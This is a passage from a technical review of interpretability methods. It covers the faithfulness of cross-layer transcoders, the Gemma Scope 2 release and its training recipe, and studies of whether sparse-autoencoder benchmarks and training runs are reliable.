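An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it in that model. They switched off latents one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the changes in later latents. Influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of these changes.

Part of that agreement is guaranteed because, as the researchers acknowledge, a latent's direct effect on the next one follows almost automatically from the weights when attention is frozen. The informative part of such a test is the indirect effect, where latent A changes latent B, which then changes latent C.

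They also made the same small changes in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful on this test. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine scores and were more accurate one layer later, but errors in the largest ones accumulated slightly faster after that.

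The tests on individual examples were more successful but less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of related latents, often by more than switching them off would, and reported the layer range with the largest effect. Single latents are harder to test. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), most CLT latents had no effect when switched off one at a time, and only about 185 per prompt on Gemma 2 2B had any. If several latents carry the same information, each can seem unimportant when tested alone.

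Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before, which is the main step for prompts like this. Barez and colleagues describe later work that fine-tunes a model to attend to fewer tokens. This makes its graphs simpler but still doesn't explain why it attends to those tokens.

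### Can a latent skip steps the model takes?

In the per-layer Copenhagen graph, Copenhagen latents activate a latent for Denmark, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The shorter CLT graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, if these interactions also occur in the original model, the CLT misrepresents how it works.

Lange and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) that training rewards such omissions. Suppose a model computes B from A at one layer, and C from B at a later one. A latent that detects A can write B at the first layer and C at the later one. The graph then shows A causing C directly, and B seems to play no part.

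They demonstrated this on a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer checks each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

where $e$ to $h$ are the first layer's outputs. If both pairs differ, the outputs add up to 2 and the neuron gives 1. Otherwise it gives 0.

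A cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents ever fired. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them each fired for one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The network itself does use the step that the transcoder skipped, because removing its second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders can't skip the step this way, and those trained on the same network found it.

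The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of the joined decoder vector. As in a crosscoder that measures length this way, the penalty for writing equally strongly to $N$ layers is at most $\sqrt{N}$ times the penalty for writing to one, so a single merged latent is penalized less than separate latents. With TopK, extra decoder directions add no penalty.

No one knows the true steps in a language model's computation, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. In a CLT they trained on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while those in per-layer graphs came about equally from all layers.

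Both patterns fit the objection, but they would also appear if the CLT were correctly merging features that persist through the model. The Gemma comparison used dictionaries from different teams, which may have trained them differently.

In their case study, Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of latents promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The verb latents also fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb latents, and the completion looked like pure memorisation.

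A researcher would draw different conclusions from the two graphs about how the model handles memorised text. The steering result favours the per-layer account, since it shows that the verb direction matters outside the licence. But it doesn't show how the model arrived at "sell", and Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right in this case.

### Replies and later evidence

One reader of Lange and colleagues' original post suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1, because a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. They liked the test but consider faithfulness a stricter requirement, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the loss encourages CLTs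 to miss such middle-layer features, and that they were working on more cases.

They also proposed penalising each layer's decoder direction separately, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers would be about $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. Another proposal is to let each latent write to only the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five would reduce the decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. However, earlier work on crosscoders found no such window that kept most of the benefit while using little compute.

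Evidence from larger models suggests that active latents don't always concentrate in the first layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* lets all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base compete for 360 active latents per token. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 each, and the last layer received fewer than one. However, layer 3 received 13.8 even though its output was easy to predict, which fits the argument that early latents are used more because they can write to more layers. The replication team found that the number of active latents per layer generally rose through the model, then dropped sharply in the last few layers.

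These counts show where latents are active but not whether they skip steps. A better test, described by Lange and colleagues, is to break the connection between two layers in the original model. If the layers only maintain the same feature, the behaviour should continue, but if the later layer uses an intermediate result from the earlier one, the behaviour should stop. They did this in the toy network but not in a language model. The similar intervention scores for the two kinds of transcoder don't show whether latents skip steps either, because changing A can have the right effect on C even in a graph that leaves out B.

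### Open tools and cheaper training

Anthropic published the method without releasing the training code. Hanna and colleagues' library now produces graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint replication. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to models of protein sequences.

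Training still takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, for a CLT with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for one with 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B. Draye and colleagues trained their Llama CLT, with about a million latents, in 17 hours on eight H100s. They divided the latents among the GPUs and skipped inactive latents when decoding. They also stored activations at lower precision and compressed them, which cut storage from about 20 terabytes to 4 but introduced an error of 12.5%.

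A better activation rule also helps. The table compares CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base with 32,768 latents per layer, from *Cross-Layer TopK*:

| Rule | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Dead latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing JumpReLU, which had many dead latents and never reached its target sparsity. Sharing the budget across layers added about half a percentage point. A version that also shared it across the batch did slightly better in training, but its unexplained variance rose to 29.0% when fixed thresholds replaced sharing across the batch.

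Designs that need fewer resources than a CLT have had mixed results. Skip connections, which let a per-layer latent influence later MLP outputs indirectly, reduced reconstruction error in the joint replication but generally didn't improve replacement scores, perhaps because they also pass on errors from earlier layers. In another design, latents share one decoder per layer, which avoids the quadratic growth. It matched a CLT with the same number of weights, but only with a skip connection added. Fine-tuning a skip transcoder on GPT-2's predictions brought its outputs closer to the original's but lowered its replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

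*Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders* tries to simplify the graph during training by letting each latent depend on only a few earlier ones. In early results, the latents and their connections were often interpretable, and reconstruction improved with more allowed connections.

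## What happens when these changes are combined?

Most experiments described so far changed one part of a dictionary's design and kept the rest fixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released publicly on 19 December 2025, combines many of these changes. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of small open language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, more than ten times as many as the Gemma 3 models contain.

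| Type | Gemma 3 models | Layers | Latents | Target L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output | All five | Every layer | 16,000 or 256,000 | 10 or 100 |
| The same, in more sizes | All five | Four layers | 16,000 to 1 million | 10, 50 or 150 |
| Transcoders, with and without a skip connection | All five | Every layer, with more settings at four | 16,000 to 256,000 | 10 to 150 |
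| Weakly causal crosscoders | All five | Four layers together | 64,000 to 1 million | 50 or 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), with and without skip connections | 270M and 1B | All layers together | 256,000 or 512,000 | 50 or 150 |

The four layers lie about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Only the residual-stream SAEs have as many as a million latents. The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

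Only the two smallest models have CLTs, probably because CLTs get so large in deeper models. The 1B model has 26 layers, so its CLT needs 351 decoder matrices, while the 27B model's 62 layers would need 1,953. A weakly causal crosscoder on four layers needs only ten, however deep the model is, but it can miss features that appear and fade between two of those layers.

### The training recipe

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for the release, describe how the parts fit together. All the released dictionaries use JumpReLU. To avoid most of the usual search over penalty strengths, the loss pulls the number of active latents toward a target $L^*$:

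$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\big(\lVert f\rVert_0 - L^*\big)^2$$

Here $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents, and having too few adds to the loss as much as having too many.

Another penalty targets latents that fire very often, which tend to be hard to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, had found that an ordinary L0 penalty does nothing to discourage them. One latent that fires on 40% of tokens and another that never fires add as much to L0 as two latents that each fire on 20%. But the sum of the squared rates is 0.16 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so a penalty on squared rates discourages the frequent latent. In their tests, this penalty removed most such latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version to eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

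That may not make the dictionary easier to understand. Smith and colleagues warn that training might only split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, and that some frequent latents may represent something real. They had not combined the penalty with a Matryoshka loss, which McDougall and colleagues also used for their SAEs. The two could conflict because the Matryoshka loss encourages broad latents in the short prefixes, while the frequency penalty discourages using a single latent for any feature present on, say, a fifth of all tokens.

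After ordinary training, the team fine-tuned a few of the dictionaries with Karvonen's combined loss, but made the weight of the KL divergence adjustable instead of always weighting both terms equally. The paper doesn't identify these dictionaries or report how much they improved.

For the chat versions of Gemma 3, the team continued training the base model's dictionaries on conversations. The user prompts came from public datasets, and Gemma generated the replies. Smith and colleagues had earlier found that adapting a base model's dictionaries worked about as well as training on chat data from scratch.

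### Starting a multilayer dictionary from single-layer ones

Multilayer dictionaries take much more computation to train, so McDougall and colleagues initialized them with weights from trained single-layer SAEs. Nesting helps because the first latents in a Matryoshka SAE are usually the most important, whereas the order in a plain SAE is arbitrary. But joining the first latents from each layer produced many duplicates, because a feature that persists through the model has a latent in several of these sets.

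The team therefore chose the latents one layer at a time:

1. Take a prefix of latents from the SAE at the earliest layer.
2. For each of these latents, compute the dot product of its decoder direction with every encoder direction in each later SAE.
3. In each later SAE, cross off the latent with the largest dot product.
4. Move to the next layer, take a prefix of the latents that remain, and repeat.

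A large dot product means that the direction the early latent writes would strongly activate the later one, so the two probably represent the same feature. But the paper mentions no minimum similarity, so if a feature exists only at an early layer, the method might cross off an unrelated latent at every later layer.

The assembled dictionary has more active latents than the team wanted. To keep training stable, they set the initial target L0 to the sum of the chosen latents' original L0 values and lowered it to the final target over 50,000 steps.

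This saves time because much of the learning is complete before the slower multilayer training begins. Single-layer SAEs train faster and are easier to spread across many chips. McDougall and colleagues don't say how many hours they saved. They did track the decoder directions of one crosscoder during training, and found that the directions moved away from their starting values but remained fairly similar to them. They take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were a good approximation.

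It could also mean that training tends to stay near its starting point. A comparison with a crosscoder trained from random weights would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one. The question matters because a dictionary built from single-layer latents may be slow to find features spread over several layers.

### What the team measured

Skip connections improved reconstruction. At equal L0, they reduced the share of variance unexplained in both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

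The team also compared attribution graphs for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". The cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents than the per-layer ones to account for a given share of the influence on the answer, and adding skip connections reduced the number for both kinds. The comparison covers only one prompt, and a graph can also have fewer latents because the cross-layer transcoder skips steps or the skip matrix carries part of the influence.

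The effect of the Matryoshka loss is unknown, because the paper doesn't compare it with training without nesting. Its only analysis of nesting shows that latents early in the order fire more often than later ones, as expected from the loss. It reports no scores for absorption, sparse probing or concept removal. Google DeepMind says Matryoshka training resolves certain flaws in the original Gemma Scope, but the direct evidence for that comes from Bussmann and colleagues' controlled comparisons on Gemma 2. McDougall and colleagues themselves list the question of whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem.

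Other researchers can't easily fill this gap with the released dictionaries, because they include no matching SAEs trained without nesting. The release does include transcoders with and without skip connections, and several random seeds for some settings. Comparing the new SAEs with those in the original Gemma Scope wouldn't isolate the effect of nesting, because the language models and the sparsity penalties also changed.

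### Independent checks

The reconstruction figures are also inflated. In many language models, a few huge activation values make one direction account for most of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a good overall score even if it misses much of the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the error with and without the dominant direction. In 12 Gemma Scope 2 residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained share of variance was typically about 2.1 times as high when that direction was excluded.

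One SAE at layer 13, with about 64,000 latents and an L0 of 60, left 11% of the total variance unexplained but 25% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A similar SAE from the original Gemma Scope, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 74, left 18% and 22%. The newer SAE looks better on the first measure and slightly worse on the second, although the different language models and L0 values also affect the comparison. Within a layer, the ratio between the two measures hardly varied, so rankings of SAEs at the same layer remain valid.

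The evidence for the transcoders is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for 30 prompts and compared transcoder features with an equal number of the MLP's strongest neurons. With 10 to 100 units active per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders from other sources did not. Something in Google's recipe seems to help, but the test doesn't show which part.

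On Gemma 3 4B, a replacement made of the strongest neurons and a linear correction changed the model's predictions less than the transcoders did. However, the replacement had been trained partly on those predictions, and it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that transcoder latents copy neurons more often in larger models. In late layers, the share of latents that copied a single neuron rose from 6% in the 1B model to 37% in the 27B model. All the transcoders compared had the same width, although the larger models have more neurons.

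### Why the team lost interest in new designs

McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". They would rather people used the dictionaries to trace large circuits or debug strange behaviour in models. Smith and colleagues had explained this change of direction earlier in 2025, after testing whether SAEs could help with a practical task.

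The task was to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training data. A linear probe trained directly on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new requests, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information.

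The latents did help the team find mistakes in the data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team corrected this before comparing the detectors.

This result was only one of the researchers' reasons for changing course. Other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and there were few clear cases where SAEs beat simpler methods. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs and should spend less effort on small improvements in reconstruction at a given L0. They still supported work that identifies and fixes a specific fault, and named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

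One reader objected that the test was unfair because a probe learns from examples of the exact concept, while an SAE learns without labels and may find concepts closer to the model's own. This is a reasonable defence of using SAEs to discover concepts, but it doesn't help someone who already knows what to look for. The experiment used the original Gemma Scope SAEs, so it doesn't show whether nesting would have narrowed the gap.

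### Distilling a reusable core

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* combines nesting with gradients. Its aim is to find a small core of latents that matter repeatedly to the model's predictions and to reuse them in new dictionaries. Each latent's score is

$$A_j = Q_{0.99}\big(\lvert f_j\,(g \cdot d_j)\rvert\big)$$

The score estimates a latent's effect on the loss as the gradient SAE does, by multiplying the latent's activation $f_j$ by the gradient's component along its decoder direction, $g \cdot d_j$. $Q_{0.99}$ takes the 99th percentile over a sample of tokens, so a few extreme tokens can't determine the score. It also gives a score of zero to any latent that fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens, so the core can contain only fairly common latents.

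The candidates are the latents in the current core and in the first group after it. The program ranks them by score and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. If four latents score 50, 30, 15 and 5, it keeps three, because the top two account for only 80%.

The first core came from a public Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Seven rounds of training followed, each using about 65,000 latents and 500 million tokens. At the start of each round, the program copied and froze the current core's encoder directions and reset everything else, including the core's biases and decoder directions. At the end of the round, it selected a new core. The final core contains the 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds.

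The number of active latents outside the core affected how stable the selection was. In shorter trials, few latents were kept from one round to the next when 20 to 80 were active, and training collapsed when 640 were active. The full run used 320.

The researchers then trained new dictionaries at L0 targets from 20 to 640, with the 197 encoder directions frozen. These matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures. The clearest gains were on absorption and on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without altering others. But automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 targets.

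In the main comparison, the core latents didn't count toward the L0 target, so the new dictionaries could use more latents per token. A version that counted them showed similar trends, so the extra latents don't explain the overall pattern.

Freezing may explain the improvement in absorption, because a frozen encoder can't rotate away from a child feature's direction. Freezing would also preserve any hedging the latent learned in an earlier round.

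As a control, the researchers trained a dictionary with 197 random encoder directions in the core. Training drove the activity of these latents toward zero, while the distilled core stayed in use. This comparison is too weak to support their conclusion that selection by gradients is essential, because latents chosen from the same Matryoshka SAE by how often they fire might have done just as well.

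The seven rounds take much more compute than training one Matryoshka SAE. Once the core exists, however, training a new dictionary with it takes no more compute than training an ordinary one. The method uses gradients only to select the core, so the finished dictionary, unlike a gradient SAE, can encode new text without them.

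## Do the reported gains survive stricter tests?

Much of the evidence for the designs above comes from SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues built because most earlier work had judged SAEs by proxy measures whose practical relevance was unclear. SAEBench scores SAEs on each measure separately, so a design's rank depends on the measure. Readers can compare the scored SAEs by design, sparsity, width and training time on the website Neuronpedia.

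Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction does not reliably bring better scores on the practical tests. The earlier results for Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) are examples. Papers that propose a new design often compare reconstruction error at equal L0, which can rank designs in nearly the reverse of their order on the practical tests.

This conclusion assumes that the practical scores are right. To check them, researchers have used artificial data.

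### Artificial data with known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate artificial activations of 768 numbers from 16,384 features, each with its own direction. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, weighted by their strengths. On average, about 34 features are present. A few features are common, most are rare, and some tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a child can be present only when its parent is present and its siblings are absent. The typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

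The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. One score is the average similarity in direction between latents and true features, after each latent is paired with a different feature. The other is each latent's F1 as a detector for the true feature it most resembles.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both measures despite poor reconstruction, though they did worse at the lowest L0, where many latents died. MP-SAEs reconstructed best but scored poorly on both measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had similar scores, between those of the other two. This pattern held when the researchers changed how strongly features were correlated, how often they occurred and how deep the trees went. But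 when feature strengths varied very widely, the plain L1 design matched the true directions best.

The experiment also suggests why matching pursuit reconstructs so well. When the researchers used fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, the share of variance explained fell for every design except MP-SAEs. It rose for MP-SAEs, even though their latents matched the true features less well. With so much overlap, some latent will usually fit the error left at each step, whether or not its feature is present.

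The comparison left out plain TopK, which did best when Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used the same data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured how closely the nearest latent matched each true feature. With 20 active latents, the average similarity was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka.

They also made a simpler dataset, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered only three. When frequencies varied, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the most common features. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance.

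Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on every input leaves training less room to find other solutions. But BatchTopK differs from TopK only in applying that limit to the whole batch instead of each token, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the two almost identical in reconstruction and repeatability on GPT-2. Such a large gap may therefore mean that the training settings suited TopK and handicapped the others. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted some of theirs to this data. The Matryoshka SAE's lead on known features is encouraging, but it still needs to be tested against TopK with both designs well tuned.

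### Which measures track the truth?

Chanin then used the artificial data to test the measures themselves, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The test used 35 SAEs, made up of the same five designs at seven L0 values each. Chanin added damaged controls, such as an SAE with random weights, and a perfect "oracle" whose latents are the 4,096 commonest true features. A good measure should rank the SAEs in roughly the order of how well their directions match the true features. The table gives the rank correlations for the 35 trained SAEs, with the number of latents each test used or zeroed in brackets:

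| Measure | Few latents | More | Most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 (1) | 0.76 (4) | 0.49 (16) |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | −0.03 (10) | 0.46 (100) | 0.60 (500) |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.65 (10) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |

Sparse probing scores agreed fairly well with how closely the SAEs matched the true features, but they left little room to show improvement. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 99%, although their average match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

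At its usual setting of ten latents, TPP was unrelated to the SAEs' true quality. SCR looks better at ten latents, but it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin varied the artificial data, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. With 50 or more latents zeroed, better SAEs got worse SCR scores. One possible reason is that a good dictionary represents a concept with a few latents, so most of the others that the test zeroes are unrelated to that concept.

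Both measures also gave odd results on a real model. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. TPP fell over time for all four SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test zeroed only ten. Taken at face value, these scores mean that training made the SAEs worse.

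Noise is a further problem. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE. With 50 latents zeroed, its TPP score averaged 0.094, but two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

This weakens several earlier results. Bussmann and colleagues' finding that Matryoshka SAEs beat six alternatives on concept removal rests entirely on SCR and TPP. The best weights for the short prefixes and the comparison of C²R with OrtSAE also depend partly on them. Unreliable scores could explain why SCR and TPP favoured different prefix weights. The absorption results don't depend on either measure. Chanin left absorption out of the audit because it measures one fault rather than overall quality, so nobody has checked it in the same way. However, the fall from 0.49 to 0.05 in Matryoshka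 SAEs is very large. The case for nesting now rests mainly on that fall and on the results from artificial data.

Small changes to a design are much harder to judge. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many shorter prefixes each training step used, with three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. On nine scores, a different version did best with each seed. A small gain on SAEBench is therefore very weak evidence of a better design if a paper trains each version only once.

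The most reliable practical measure was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. On this measure, a difference of about 0.01 between two SAEs is enough to exceed the noise.

The audit has limits too. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*, and the results for known features depend on how realistic the artificial data is. That data contains no text and doesn't come from a language model, so Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL against ground truth.

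### Can random dictionaries do as well?

Korznikov and colleagues tested the measures on real activations by handicapping the SAEs. If a high score shows that an SAE has learned the model's features, a trained SAE should clearly beat one with random parts. They trained three such baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, and each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
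- A frozen encoder keeps random encoder directions, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
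| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so the measures can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for RAVEL. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. In significance tests at two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

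The baselines are also less random than they sound. A soft-frozen latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction still has a component of length 0.6 that can point in any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can raise the latent's similarity to almost any feature from about 0.02 to about 0.6.

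The frozen decoder is a weak control for a different reason. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and in this baseline the encoder trains freely. In Chanin's audit, shuffling the decoder directions among the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE changed its five-latent probing score only from 0.858 to 0.857 and left its interpretability score at 0.790. The frozen encoder is the better control here, and it did clearly worse than the trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

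Chanin also tested an SAE with an entirely random encoder and decoder, adjusted to the same L0 as the Gemma Scope SAE. It did worse on all six measures, including RAVEL (0.29 against 0.70) and interpretability (0.69 against 0.79), so these tests do detect learning. But the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, since even this random SAE scored 0.74 on five-latent probing.

In some settings, a test barely separates a trained SAE from a failed baseline. On Llama 3 8B, one of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. They recommend training their three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the difference on each measure, which seems sensible. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.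 They didn't test transcoders or crosscoders.

### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If an SAE recovers the model's own features, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that separate runs shared only about 30% of their latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, to measure how often individual latents reappear across runs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. This figure isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the two studies used different dictionaries and defined a shared latent differently.

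They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The designs they compared differed considerably:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
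| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

The oldest design is the most repeatable but has the worst reconstruction, so repeatability alone is a poor way to rank designs. Mistakes can also repeat across runs. Absorbing a parent feature lowers the training loss, so training encourages it in every run.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share for TopK fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

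Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Unstable latents respond mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

The unstable latents point in different directions from run to run, but they lie in much the same part of activation space. They may therefore be different sets of axes for the same region. To test this explanation, the researchers made artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features reliably but found different directions in the plane in each run.

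Repeatability tests can also detect a failure that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high interpretability scores, but few reappeared across runs.

Their remedy is to pool latents from several runs, remove near-duplicates, and start a new SAE from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. The method requires several training runs instead of one.

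They didn't test Matryoshka SAEs, and the result for HierarchicalTopK doesn't apply to them because HierarchicalTopK doesn't nest the dictionary. But they cite work by Wang and colleagues in which requiring increasingly long prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation made latents more consistent between runs.

### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

An SAE's encoder has to estimate all the latents' values in one step. Classical sparse coding has no encoder and solves a small optimisation problem for every activation instead. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, adapt it to neural networks. Each training step works as follows:

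1. With the dictionary fixed, the program searches for the non-negative values that minimise $\tfrac12\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$ for each activation.
2. It keeps the latents this search selected and readjusts their values without the L1 penalty, which removes shrinkage.
3. With the values fixed, it updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty applies when very similar latents are active on the same input.

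Choi and colleagues compared sparse coding with six SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs and MP-SAEs, on 16 kinds of artificial data. Each had 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 features, which were equally common in some sets and very unequally common in others. The SAEs generally did well when the features were few and equally common, and much worse otherwise. With equally common features, the average similarity between TopK's learned directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 for 3,072 features to 0.18 for 12,288. Sparse coding recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 cases. The SAEs' dependence on the data may explain why earlier studies with artificial features disagreed about whether SAEs work.

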